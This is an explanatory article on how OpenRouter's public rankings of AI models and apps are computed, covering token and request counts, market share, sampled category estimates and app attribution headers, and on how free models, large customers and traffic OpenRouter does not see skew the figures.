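# OpenRouter's public usage rankings of AI models and apps, and how they are computed

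## What OpenRouter is and what its rankings pages have shown over time

OpenRouter is a company that gives software developers access to several hundred AI models through a single interface. It also publishes figures on how much its customers use each model, each organisation that makes models, and each application built on them. The figures appear on a public rankings page and a companion page for applications, and are read well beyond the company's customers. OpenRouter says the users of its data include Reuters, economists at MIT and Boston University, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which used request counts to gauge how widely a model had spread.

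OpenRouter was founded in early 2023. In August 2026, OpenRouter (2026) reported that over 10 million developers and companies were sending more than 10 trillion tokens a day to more than 400 models through its service. A token is the unit of text, often part of a word, that a model reads and writes. By November 2026, the ten busiest models alone handled over 19 trillion tokens in a single day. Customers buy credit to spend on any of the models, and OpenRouter charges a 5.5% fee on the credit, according to Payments Dive, a trade news site.

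The August figures came with news of OpenRouter's sale to Stripe, the payments company. Stripe did not disclose the price. Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026) notes that investors had valued OpenRouter at a reported $1.3 billion months earlier. *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+* (Dina, 2026) cites estimates of $7.5 billion from the New York Times and more than $8 billion from Axios. OpenRouter expected the deal to close within weeks. It promised that its name and product would stay the same, and that no parent company would influence its commitment to treat every model equally.

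### One request, from app to provider and back

Suppose a programmer asks Kilo Code, a coding assistant that runs inside a text editor, to fix a bug using the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The app combines the programmer's message with its own instructions, the relevant files and the earlier turns of the conversation, and sends this text to OpenRouter with the model's name. That call counts as one request, whatever its length, and the tokens in the text are its prompt tokens.

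OpenRouter then picks a provider, the company whose servers will run the model for this request. DeepSeek is the model author, the organisation that made the model, but several companies may offer the same model, and any of them could handle the request. *Hugging Face and OpenRouter join forces* (Hanouti, Mustar and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenRouter chooses among more than 80 providers based on live measurements of each. For most of its history, OpenRouter mainly sent traffic to the cheapest provider. By November 2026, it had rebuilt the router so that speed and reliability count alongside price.

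The provider runs the model and returns an answer, which OpenRouter passes back to Kilo Code. The tokens the model produces, including any reasoning it writes out before answering, are completion tokens. If the app sent 20,000 tokens and got 1,000 back, OpenRouter adds 21,000 tokens to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's total and one request to DeepSeek's, whichever provider ran the model. It also adds the 21,000 tokens to Kilo Code's total if the app identified itself in the request headers.

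OpenRouter often lists more than one variant of a model, such as a paid one and a free one, and each variant has its own total and rank. In late October 2026, the free variant of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth on the weekly leaderboard with 12.6 trillion tokens, while the paid variant had 1.47 trillion and did not make the top ten.

DeepSeek and Anthropic can each count the traffic on their own servers, but they can't see each other's. OpenRouter stands between customers and both companies, so it can count use of their models in the same way and on the same day, though only for customers who come through OpenRouter. That group grew on 16 November 2026, when Hugging Face, the main public site for downloadable models, retired the router behind its Inference Providers service and began sending the service's language-model requests through OpenRouter.

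### The pages in late 2026

The rankings page has several charts that do not all count the same thing, though it looks like a single ranking. The apps page adds another chart.

| Chart or page | What it counts | What it lists |
|---|---|---|
| Top Models | Tokens | The nine most-used models in each period, with the rest grouped as "Others" |
| LLM Leaderboard | Tokens | Models over the last day, week or month, plus a list of the fastest growing |
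| Market Share | Text requests | Model authors, week by week |
| Categories and Languages | Tokens, estimated from a sample | Models by type of use or by natural language |
| Programming | Tokens, on a sample of requests | Models by programming language, such as Python |
| Context Length | Requests | Models by the length of the request |
| Benchmarks | Test scores | Models by measured ability |
| Apps page | Tokens | Applications that have made their use public |

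The leaderboard is the part of the rankings pages that people quote most readily, and its order can differ considerably between the daily, weekly and monthly tabs. In the copy of the page from the second week of November 2026, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was first on all three, with 7.19 trillion tokens for the day, 55.4 trillion for the week and 149 trillion for the month. Hy4, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, was second for the day and third for the week but missing from the month's top ten, where its older preview version was sixth. Hy4 had only just come out, so the total for the trailing thirty days included few days of its use.

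The fourth tab, New & Trending, ranks models by percentage growth from one week to the next. Any model with at least a million tokens in the current week qualifies, so models with very little usage can rank near those with a lot. Hy4 led the November list with 16 trillion tokens, while a variant of Claude Haiku 4.5 was tenth with 28.6 million. Crouton Alpha was second, with its author listed only as "stealth", OpenRouter's label for anonymous models that developers can test under a code name.

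Market Share groups models by author and counts requests instead of tokens. For the week beginning 2 November, DeepSeek had 31.8% of text requests, OpenAI 19.3% and Anthropic 5.8%. The percentage beside each share is the change in that author's number of requests since the week before, not the change in its share. Z.ai's −38% that week means it received 38% fewer requests.

The Context Length chart also counts requests, and some models rank high there but are not in the leaderboard's top ten. In the chart's 10K band (requests on the scale of ten thousand tokens), the named model with the most requests that week was Jev 1.13, from an author listed as Typesafe, with 636 million. For the breakdowns by type of use and by language, OpenRouter estimates weekly token totals by scaling up a sample, whereas the leaderboard's totals are full counts of public traffic.

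The Benchmarks section is the only part of the page that covers model quality. It uses scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, and Design Arena, which rates them through head-to-head contests. OpenRouter also runs its own tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and reports each model's median accuracy across the providers that serve it. OpenRouter says the usage charts do not measure a model's quality, how many people use it, or how much they spend.

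OpenRouter ranks public apps by tokens on a separate page, which it calls a marketplace. Visitors can filter the list by category, such as coding, or by subcategory, such as command-line agents.

### How the pages changed

It is unclear when OpenRouter launched its first rankings page or when its pages for individual models first carried daily totals. The public data go back to 1 January 2025, but OpenRouter released that dataset only in 2026, so its start date does not show when any page launched. The datable record picks up on 4 August 2025 with *Usage charts for my LLM tool against OpenRouter* (Willison, 2025). In it, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on AI tools, described OpenRouter's statistics on the most popular models and linked to a page showing daily use of his own plugin, with a chart running back to 5 July. Individual apps therefore had public usage pages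 by the summer of 2025.

The earliest saved copy of the rankings page itself is from a few months later. A saved copy's storage date can be much later than its content, so the newest models listed are a better guide to its age. By that measure, the earliest copy is from late November 2025, since it includes a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Pro stamped 17 November. OpenRouter already offered charts by type of use, natural language and programming language, along with counts of tool calls (a model's calls on outside software) and of images. The type-of-use chart may well be older than that copy.

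Two features of the November 2025 page have since changed. Market Share measured tokens, and xAI, the maker of Grok, led with 28.6% of about 5.6 trillion, ahead of Google with 19.6% and Anthropic with 13.2%. The page also listed the twenty "Top Apps", led by two coding agents, Kilo Code with 111 billion tokens and Cline with 84.3 billion.

OpenRouter kept adding to the page over the following winter. It announced rankings for long-context models on 18 December 2025, and by January 2026 its *AI Model Rankings* page listed a Context Length chart. A copy of the page from later that month also includes the weekly Top Models chart. OpenRouter's *February Release Spotlight* then announced scatter charts of benchmark scores, the first measures of quality in this record to appear beside the measures of use.

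OpenRouter next moved its app rankings to a separate page. In late February 2026, *AI Model Rankings* still included Top Apps, by then led by OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, with 316 billion tokens. The site's menu had no entry for apps at that point, but by about early April it had one, next to the entry for *AI Model Rankings*.

On 26 May 2026, OpenRouter's *Changelog* (2026) announced a public data endpoint, an address from which a program can fetch the daily token totals of the top fifty models. Before that, anyone who wanted the numbers behind the charts had to copy them from the page. By July, OpenRouter's *Data API* also covered app rankings, benchmark scores and how traffic was divided among tasks. Users needed an OpenRouter key and had to cite the company with the date and time of the data, which did not yet have an open licence.

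Between the August and early September versions of the documentation, OpenRouter's *Data API* placed the data under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy, republish and build on the material, including commercially, if they credit the source. The licence covers the aggregated figures but not data about individual users or customers. The text kept an older statement that OpenRouter does not intend the dataset for a competing free service, which fits poorly with a licence that allows redistribution. By late October, OpenRouter had added a CC BY notice to the rankings page and replaced the previous winter's one-line chart descriptions with several paragraphs on what it counts.

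Those paragraphs show that the Market Share chart switched from counting tokens to counting requests, the change that matters most when comparing old figures with new ones. In early April 2026 the page still described the chart as a comparison of "token share by model author". Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis dated 14 April, could still take a full year of weekly token counts for each author from the page. In the copy from late October, which covers the week beginning 19 October, OpenRouter says that the chart counts requests. The switch therefore happened on an unknown date in the six months between.

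That chart now counts every request equally, regardless of length, so its older and newer percentages aren't directly comparable. xAI's 28.6% in November 2025 was a share of tokens, and DeepSeek's 31.8% a year later was a share of requests. The daily dataset still counts tokens, so adding up each author's models there approximates the old measure. The totals are inexact because the dataset combines all models outside the day's top fifty into a single row with no author.

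## How a model's total, rank and share are calculated

To compute the ranking, OpenRouter removes private traffic, totals each variant's remaining tokens by day, and adds up those daily totals over the last one, seven or thirty complete days.

### What counts towards a total

OpenRouter stores the number of prompt and completion tokens for each request and builds the rankings from those records, so it doesn't need to read prompts to compute a model's total.

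Completion tokens include reasoning, so a model that reasons at length before a one-line reply gets a higher total than one that gives the same reply without reasoning first.

Prompt tokens include text that the provider has already processed. Apps often send the same opening text many times, so providers cache their work on it and charge less when they reuse it. OpenRouter's *Prompt Caching* gives a sample usage record with 10,339 prompt tokens, 10,318 of them from the cache, and 60 completion tokens. The total is 10,399, so the prompt count includes cached tokens in full. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, in a copy from November 2026, also lists cached tokens as part of the input total. The rankings almost certainly count cached tokens in full too, although OpenRouter does not say so explicitly, because it defines the ranking total as prompt tokens plus completion tokens, the same two fields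 as in the usage record.

OpenAI charges a quarter or a half of the normal input price for cached text, depending on the model, so caching can cut a customer's bill sharply without changing the model's total.

OpenRouter takes its token counts from each provider's own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one model's tokenizer cuts a page into 1,000 tokens and another's cuts it into 1,200, the second model is credited with 20% more tokens for the same text. OpenRouter warns that token counts are not directly comparable between providers, and it doesn't adjust for the difference. In one November 2026 week, Step 5 Preview, from the Chinese company StepFun, had 7.15 trillion tokens and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had 7.1 trillion. That difference is too small to show which model handled more text.

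Before calculating totals, OpenRouter removes requests that a user or app keeps private. In July 2026 it listed private models, private endpoints and "zero-data-retention" traffic (requests sent on the condition that nobody stores their contents) among the exclusions. Models with no tokens on a given day also drop out, which mostly affects services measured in other units, such as transcription by the second of audio. Models that turn text into numbers for search can still appear if their usage is reported in tokens, as Cohere's Embed 5 Pro did in November.

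### From daily totals to a rank

OpenRouter groups the remaining requests by day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). In November, a UTC day ends at 4 p.m. in California and 8 a.m. the next day in Beijing. The Today tab shows the most recent complete day, not the day in progress. The data endpoint includes the day in progress if a program requests it, and the numbers can change between calls minutes apart.

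OpenRouter gives each dated release of a model its own total, as it does each variant. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has one release from September 2026 and another from 17 October, which OpenRouter lists as "DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017". In the November week they held first and second place, with 55.4 trillion and 17.5 trillion tokens. Readers have to add the two to get the model's overall total of 72.9 trillion.

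The split also distorts growth figures. In late October the newer release was up 382% on the week before and the older one was down 41%. Their combined usage, worked out from those percentages, had grown by about 43%. Much of the newer release's growth came from customers switching from the older one. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨DeepSeek独占平台四分之一，三位匿名模型“转正”后走向分化*, part of a weekly series on a Chinese technology news site, describes the same migration a week later. The new release kept the existing access point, so developers could switch without changing their code.

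OpenRouter adds up each variant's daily totals over a trailing window and ranks the variants from highest to lowest. The change beside each total is measured against the previous window of the same length. The window moves forward every day, so two correct weekly rankings can differ. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨新模型集体亮相，匿名“面包块”引新一轮猜谜* covers the week to 8 November and puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash third with 13.2 trillion tokens, just ahead of Tencent's Hy4 with 12.8 trillion. In OpenRouter's table from about the same time, Hy4 is third with 16 trillion and GLM 5.3 Flash is fourth with 12.1 trillion.

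The two tables are consistent if OpenRouter's week ended one day later, on 9 November. Hy4 came out on 4 November, so moving the window forward a day added 3.18 trillion tokens to its total and removed none. GLM 5.3 Flash gained 1.51 trillion from the new day but lost about 2.6 trillion from the day that dropped out. A weekly rank is therefore incomplete without its end date, which OpenRouter prints above the leaderboard.

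For the New & Trending tab, OpenRouter calculates growth as:

growth = (this week's tokens − last week's tokens) ÷ last week's tokens × 100

OpenRouter can't calculate growth for models with no total for the previous week, so it lists up to five of them first. The million-token floor applies to the current week's total, so a small total the week before can still produce a large percentage, although OpenRouter says the floor prevents this. In late October, the batch variant of Mistral's Codestral 2508 ranked sixth with 6.33 million tokens and growth of more than 999%, so its total for the previous week was under 600,000 tokens.

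### The models grouped as "Others"

The Top Models chart names nine models and groups the rest as "Others", which can make up a large part of the total. DoNews put OpenRouter's total for the week to 8 November at 210 trillion tokens. Its figures for the leading models imply that more than a third of those tokens came from models outside the top nine, and about a fifth from models outside the top twenty.

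The data endpoint lists fifty variants a day instead of nine and combines the rest in a row named "other". These rows add up to all public tokens for the day, so a variant's share is its token count divided by that sum. The "other" row mixes counts from many tokenizers, and OpenRouter advises treating it as a rough magnitude only.

A variant that falls outside the top fifty on a given day may still have users, but the endpoint counts its tokens for that day under "other". If it ranks 48th on Monday and 53rd on Tuesday, it has its own figure only for Monday. Adding up the daily rows will therefore often understate a small model's weekly total.

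### One coding job and 740 chats

Counting tokens gives the most weight to software agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task and resend the whole history with each call.

Suppose a coding agent makes twenty calls to fix a bug. The first prompt has 10,000 tokens, each later prompt has 2,000 more than the one before, and the model returns 500 tokens each time. The last prompt has 48,000 tokens. The totals are:

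- prompt tokens: 20 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 580,000
- completion tokens: 20 × 500 = 10,000
- all tokens: 590,000

A short chat with one question and one answer might use 800 tokens, so the agent's single job adds as much to the model's total as about 740 such chats.

Most of those 590,000 tokens are repeats. If every prompt contains the previous one in full, the model has already processed 532,000 of the 580,000 prompt tokens. If all of these repeats were cached and billed at a quarter of the normal price, the customer would pay for the equivalent of 181,000 prompt tokens, but the ranking would still count all 580,000. Doubling the number of calls from twenty to forty would more than triple the total, to 1.98 million tokens.

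Prompts also make up most real traffic. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses daily figures collected from OpenRouter's model pages between January and April 2025. The average model received 734 million prompt tokens a day and produced 55 million completion tokens, so prompts were about 93% of the total.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z of more than 100 trillion tokens, found a similar balance in late 2025. The average request had grown from about 1,500 prompt tokens to more than 6,000, and the average completion from about 150 tokens to 400. Coding requests drove most of the growth in prompt length and often exceeded 20,000 tokens. A high token total can therefore come from many users, longer prompts, or agents that take more steps to do the same work, and you can't tell which from the total alone.

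### Share of tokens and share of requests

The Market Share chart now counts requests, so the agent's job counts as 20 and the 740 chats count as 740. An author whose models mostly run long agent jobs will have a larger share of tokens than of requests.

The DoNews tally to 8 November covers the same seven days as OpenRouter's Market Share figures for the week beginning 2 November, so the two shares can be compared. Each token share below is the total for an author's models in the top twenty, divided by the platform's 210 trillion tokens. These shares are minimums because they exclude any models the author has outside the top twenty. DoNews gives no total for the preview version of Hy4, but it ranked thirteenth, which implies 3.3 trillion tokens or slightly more.

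| Author | Tokens in the top twenty | Share of tokens, at least | Share of text requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 76.9 trillion | 36.6% | 31.8% |
| Z.ai | 16.9 trillion | 8.0% | 7.4% |
| Tencent | 16.1 trillion | 7.7% | 2.3% |
| Stealth (anonymous models) | 4.3 trillion | 2.0% | 2.5% |

DeepSeek leads in both tokens and requests, and its shares of the two are fairly close. Tencent's share of tokens, however, is more than three times its share of requests. The average request to a Tencent model must have been much longer than the platform average, unless tokenizers differ far more than usual. Either figure could correctly be reported as Tencent's "market share".

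A model's share also depends on which total its tokens are divided by. DoNews gives the anonymous model Crouton Alpha 2.57% for the week, which is its share of tokens among the top twenty models. Its share of all tokens on the platform was 2.0%. The same article uses the platform-wide total for DeepSeek's 36.6%.

OpenRouter does not explain in Market Share what makes a request a "text request". In the 10K band of the Context Length chart for the same week, two versions of Typesafe's Jev received 978 million requests, more than the 874 million received by the four DeepSeek models named in the band. Yet Typesafe is not among the nine authors in Market Share, where the smallest named share is 2.3%. Either 978 million is a very small part of all text requests, or OpenRouter does not count calls to Jev as text.

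### Full counts and estimates

The daily dataset's breakdowns by context length and by type of input or output, such as images or audio, are full counts, like the leaderboard totals. OpenRouter needs only a token count to place a request in a length band. It classifies only a sample of requests by subject, such as law or programming, because that requires looking at the text itself.

According to Aubakirova and colleagues, in 2025 OpenRouter took a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts and responses and passed up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt to a Google service that sorts text by topic. The service returned one or more topics, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the study excluded any topic that scored below 0.5. The researchers, who saw only the labels and not the prompts, then grouped the topics into broader categories. "Roleplay", for example, combined roleplaying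 games, adult content and some creative dialogue.

At a sampling rate of 0.25%, each sampled request represents 400 requests. *State of AI*, a16z's announcement of the study, put OpenRouter's traffic at more than a trillion tokens a day in late 2025, so a typical day's sample would have held about 2.5 billion tokens. That is plenty for estimating a large category such as programming. Estimates for small categories are less certain, because one sampled request of 500,000 tokens adds 200 million tokens to the estimate.

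A larger sample would not fix the 1,000-character limit. In English, 1,000 characters is roughly 250 tokens, so the classifier would have labelled the coding agent's last prompt of 48,000 tokens from about half a percent of its text. If that opening text was the app's standing instructions, the label described the app more than the task.

The study's best-known finding on categories is that programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% late in the year. Sampling error can't explain a rise that large, but the 11% figure is less reliable because, according to the study, consistent labels began only in May 2025. The measure is also unclear, since the text has a share of tokens and the chart's caption has a share of queries. These would differ considerably because coding prompts are several times longer than others.

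OpenRouter still samples prompts but no longer states the rate. Its June 2026 privacy documentation says only that it categorizes a "small number" of prompts, using a model that keeps no data. The 0.25% rate and the use of the Google service are therefore details from 2025 and may be out of date. The sample may also now include different users. Aubakirova and colleagues write that OpenRouter classified prompts with users' consent, under a scheme that gave them a discount for sharing data. The June text implies that OpenRouter also categorizes prompts from users who have not opted in, and stores those labels anonymously. A sample limited to people who accepted a discount would probably lean towards cheaper models, so figures from the two periods may not be comparable.

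The data endpoint offers weekly and monthly estimates, but not daily ones, for twelve use categories, including programming, roleplay, finance and health. The monthly estimates are rougher than the weekly ones because OpenRouter assigns each week to the month in which it starts.

For its newer task labels, such as code generation and web search, OpenRouter publishes each task's share of requests and share of tokens over the last seven days, but not totals. These shares exclude traffic that the classifier could not label, so a task listed at 20% of tokens has 20% of the labelled tokens and less than 20% of all tokens in the sample.

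## What free models, heavy users and missing traffic do to the figures

A model can process trillions of tokens on OpenRouter without being widely used, because its maker may be offering it for free or a single customer may be sending most of the traffic. A model with many users can also rank low because most of them use it directly through its maker.

### Free and anonymous models

OpenRouter's leaderboard counts free tokens the same way as paid ones, whether they come from a free variant or from an anonymous model offered free for a limited time before its maker reveals its name. While a model is free, developers have little reason to shorten their prompts or stop an agent that is making no progress, so the same number of people can produce many more tokens.

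Ox Alpha, an anonymous free model, had been on OpenRouter for three days when the week ended on 23 August 2026. DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨调用量整体大涨24%，神秘模型Ox Alpha空降榜首* (2026) lists it as tied for first place with DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, at 11.6 trillion tokens each. The DeepSeek model was available for all seven days, so Ox Alpha's average daily use while available was more than twice as high. The platform's weekly total grew by 18.1 trillion tokens, and Ox Alpha's use equalled 64% of that growth.

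Z.ai then confirmed that Ox Alpha was its GLM 5.3 Flash. The free test had ended by the week to 6 September, when DoNews reported the released version in third place with 12.4 trillion tokens, double the week before. It was still third in the week to 22 November, with 12.2 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The platform's weekly token volume had nearly doubled in the meantime, so the model's share fell from 10.8% to 5.8%.

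Space Bunny Alpha, which had a similar launch, appeared on 23 September and had processed 13.9 trillion tokens by the 27th, enough for third place in DoNews' *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (2026). Outsiders soon guessed that MiniMax had made it, because its tokenizer gave the same counts as MiniMax's models on all 50 test strings. MiniMax later released it as M3.1 Flash. The model processed 13.7 trillion tokens in its last free week. In the next week, to 1 November, the paid version processed 6.23 trillion and ranked eighth.

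DoNews says more than half of the use survived the switch, but its own figures work out to 45%. Even 45% is slightly too high, because the paid variant already had some customers before the free period ended. It is also a share of tokens, so the share of customers who stayed could be much higher or lower.

A third anonymous model, Owl Alpha, was LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It dropped out of the weekly top twenty after Meituan revealed the model's name in late June, and had not returned by November. DoNews points out that Meituan does not treat OpenRouter as a main sales channel, so the model may have users elsewhere. DoNews also cautions that we can't tell from GLM 5.3 Flash's high rank how much of its later demand came from people who had tried Ox Alpha.

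A single paid week is weak evidence too. StepFun's Step 5 Preview had also been free for a time. Its token usage fell about 70% in one week of October and rose 72% the next, which left it at about half its starting level.

The same problem affects older figures. xAI had 28.6% of tokens in November 2025, when some of its models were free. Aubakirova and colleagues left xAI out of their chart of programming use by model author for this reason. They also suspected that in late November, free access through consumer apps had brought xAI a wave of users who weren't developers.

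### Paid tokens and spending

Free models explain individual jumps in the rankings but not the platform's growth. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports that paid tokens rose 44-fold between the week of 5 January 2026 and the week of 16 November. All public tokens rose about 33-fold over roughly the same period, from 6.4 trillion a week to 210 trillion, so paid use seems to have grown at least as fast as free use. The comparison is rough because the paid figures also exclude resellers and customers who use their own accounts with a provider. a16z's *Jevons or Bust* likewise found that free tokens played a "surprisingly small role" while OpenRouter's token use quintupled and the price per token fell by about two-thirds.

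Spending rose by 7.6 times, much less than tokens did, because the average price per token fell by 83%. In 2026, sellers charged less and customers moved to cheaper models, both of which lowered the average price. In the latest four weeks of the data, paid tokens rose 39% from the previous four weeks, while spending did not grow.

These are OpenRouter's own figures. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, 2026) takes the same trend from a post on the company's blog about the Jevons paradox, the idea that people spend more on something in total when it becomes cheaper to use. OpenRouter tests this with price elasticity, which compares the growth in tokens with the fall in price. At an elasticity of 1, extra use cancels out lower prices and spending stays the same. Elasticity was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November.

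Kedrosky describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, which overstates the change. An elasticity of zero would mean that lower prices brought no extra use, but at 1.2, customers were still buying many more tokens as prices fell. The working paper *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* also found short-run elasticities just above one.

Prices differ so much between models that a ranking by spending would have a different order. In the 2025 data, customers paid an average of $1.94 per million tokens for Claude Sonnet 4 and $0.15 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. Gemini 2.0 Flash therefore had to process about 13 times as many tokens to bring in the same money.

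### One large customer or many small ones

Payment is better evidence of demand than free use, but it doesn't show how many customers there are. For example, OpenRouter offered two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that Luna's daily tokens rose to 13.8 times their earlier level and Terra's to 5.6 times. Those of Sol, an undiscounted model in the same family, rose to only 1.1 times.

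More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the promotion, and about 32% of them used either model in the six days after it ended. Yet the two models' daily tokens were 38% higher in those six days than during the promotion. If few new customers joined, those who remained averaged more than four times as many daily tokens as customers had during the promotion (1.38 ÷ 0.32 = 4.3).

In a post on X, OpenRouter attributed the higher total mostly to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. Six days is a short time, so some of the missing customers may have come back later. Separately from the promotion, OpenAI had cut Luna's list price by 80% on 30 July, which may have helped to keep the large customers.

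OpenRouter could see this because it has the customer records. Outsiders have only the totals, from which they can conclude little, as Tencent's Hy3 preview shows. In late May 2026, Hy3 preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash each had over 50% more tokens than Claude in the weekly ranking. DeepSeek's model was well known, but developers had hardly discussed Hy3, and its published test scores were weaker than those of other Chinese models.

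Hy3 preview switched from free to paid on about 8 May, and its use held steady for more than two weeks afterwards, so the free period does not explain its continued use. Use would have fallen after a short promotion or a single burst of testing.

Hy3 also wasn't the cheapest capable model. Its list price of 6.6 cents per million prompt tokens was below DeepSeek V4 Flash's 10 cents, but most prompt tokens in agent work come from the cache, and DeepSeek charged far less for those. After caching, customers paid an average of about 3.4 cents per million prompt tokens for Hy3 and 1.8 cents for V4 Flash when DeepSeek itself ran the model.

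A popular app can also push a model up the ranking by making it the default, as Kilo Code did in September 2025 when it offered xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 for free. But the five largest public apps using Hy3 accounted for less than 1% of its traffic. All of Hy3's traffic went through one provider, SiliconFlow, which had previously handled relatively little traffic on OpenRouter.

The best guess is that one large application was using Hy3 to process data in bulk and did not identify itself to OpenRouter. That fits the steady use, the lack of discussion and the tiny share from known apps. But thousands of small customers who didn't identify their apps would produce the same chart. OpenRouter would have to publish the number of customers per model, or the share of tokens from the largest few customers, to rule out either explanation.

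Agents make it easier for a few customers to dominate the token counts. Programs send a credential called an API key with their requests. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that keys OpenRouter classed as agentic produced 76% of October's 790 trillion tokens, up from 8% a year earlier. One such key might belong to a hobbyist or to a product with thousands of users. Spending outside OpenRouter is already very uneven. Fortune (2026), citing data from the corporate-card company Ramp, reports that the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

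### Use that OpenRouter does not see

Aubakirova and colleagues say that OpenRouter's data cover one platform and give only a partial view of language model use, leaving out company use outside OpenRouter, models that people run on their own machines, and closed internal systems. In the same study, they also call the data a "representative cross-section" of how developers and end users call language models, which is a less safe description. OpenRouter's customers chose to use it, and if they differ from everyone else, even a huge sample of them can be unrepresentative.

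OpenRouter's users differ from other AI users in at least two ways. The data company YipitData describes them as probably price-sensitive, and found that they moved to cheaper models much faster than other groups of customers. Kedrosky describes them as mostly developers and others keen to try the newest models. ChatGPT use through a monthly subscription does not appear in the rankings. A company that has settled on Claude and spends heavily on it has good reason to buy directly from Anthropic, since OpenRouter adds a fee.

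The rankings therefore probably understate use of models from the large American laboratories, which sell mainly through their own services. In the week to 27 September, Claude Sonnet 5 was the only Claude model left in OpenRouter's top twenty, ranked twentieth with 1.46 trillion tokens. In Ramp's data for the same month, about 45% of American businesses' AI usage went to frontier models, the most capable and usually most expensive ones. The two figures measure different things, but someone who looked only at OpenRouter might think businesses had nearly stopped using Claude.

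Small open models are also undercounted, in their case because they are the models people most often run on their own hardware. Aubakirova and colleagues accept that total use of these models may have grown while their share on OpenRouter fell.

Nobody appears to have published a firm estimate of OpenRouter's share of all AI use. Such an estimate would require comparable token counts from the large AI labs, the cloud companies and everyone who runs models privately. Without it, you can't scale OpenRouter's figures up to the whole market.

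The rankings are still useful because they are public, OpenRouter updates them daily, and they record customers' actual use of models rather than what people remember in surveys or how models perform on tests. They are most useful for showing large changes over time. In the week to 24 November 2025, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, according to Yicai Global's figures. A year later there were six. No single free offer or large customer could plausibly explain a shift across that many models, many of them paid.

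Small changes are harder to interpret because OpenRouter's customer base changes too. The platform's total rose 8.2% in the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, when Hugging Face began sending its language-model requests through OpenRouter. Some of that increase may be existing use that had started to pass through OpenRouter.

### Chinese and American shares

News reports often present the rankings as a contest between countries. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), published in the Global Times, said that "AI models worldwide" processed 172 trillion tokens from 5 to 11 October. Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion of these and American models 18.97 trillion. The 172 trillion total covers only OpenRouter, and the two countries' figures leave 66.29 trillion tokens, or 39%, unaccounted for.

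Most of the missing tokens almost certainly belong to Chinese and American models too. The article names the top five models, all Chinese, whose tokens add up to 81.82 trillion. That leaves 4.92 trillion of the Chinese total, which would fit a sixth Chinese model in ninth place, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 5.02 trillion. The remaining 13.95 trillion American tokens are about right for two models in sixth and seventh place. The country totals therefore seem to cover only the nine models that OpenRouter names in its Top Models chart and to leave out everything in "Others".

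In its report on the week to 22 November, Yicai Global says it uses the top nine and warns that the figures are not shares of the global market. DoNews adds up the top twenty. The table gives each country's tokens as a share of OpenRouter's full total.

| Week ending | Source | Models added up | Chinese | American | Not assigned to either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 October | Chu | Top nine (inferred) | 50.4% | 11.0% | 38.5% |
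| 1 November | DoNews | Top twenty | 60.1% | 19.9% | 20.1% |
| 22 November | Yicai Global | Top nine | 52.9% | 9.1% | 37.9% |

Every share in the table is a minimum. In the table, the American share nearly doubles in three weeks and then halves. Much of that swing is probably due to differences in how many models were counted, since American models are more common further down the list.

Growth rates have the same weakness. Chu reports that Chinese models' tokens grew by 50.96% in the October week and American models' by 17.1%, a combined increase of about 32 trillion. The whole platform grew by only 6 trillion. To account for the difference, use of all the other models would have had to fall by 26 trillion in a week. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that different models were in the top nine the week before. A model that climbs from tenth to ninth adds all its tokens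 to its country's count, not just the tokens it gained that week.

Anonymous models distort the country figures further. DoNews reported that the Chinese share of the top twenty fell from 68.1% to 58.6% in the week Ox Alpha appeared, but it had not assigned Ox Alpha to any country. The model later proved to be Chinese, and if DoNews had counted it that way, the share would have risen to about 74%.

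The country also refers to where a model's maker is based, not where its users are. In the 2025 study, 83% of tokens were in English and 5% in simplified Chinese, so heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter is not a sign of heavy use in China. The October figures show only that the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine processed 86.74 trillion tokens, about half of the platform's total that week.

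## How use is credited to applications

OpenRouter credits a request to an app only if the request includes the app's web address. The address goes in a header, a labelled line that a program sends alongside the prompt. Developers usually write this header into their software, so every copy sends it.

### From a header to an entry

OpenRouter identifies an app by the address in the request's HTTP-Referer header. If it already has an app at that address, it adds the request's tokens to that app's total; otherwise, it creates a new app.

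Two optional headers describe the app. X-OpenRouter-Title sets or changes its display name, and the older form, X-Title, still works. X-OpenRouter-Categories places the app in categories such as terminal coding agents or roleplay. OpenRouter drops any category it doesn't recognise, without returning an error.

Programs in development often run at "localhost", the address every computer uses for itself. OpenRouter tracks a localhost app only if it also sends a title, presumably because many unrelated programs share the address.

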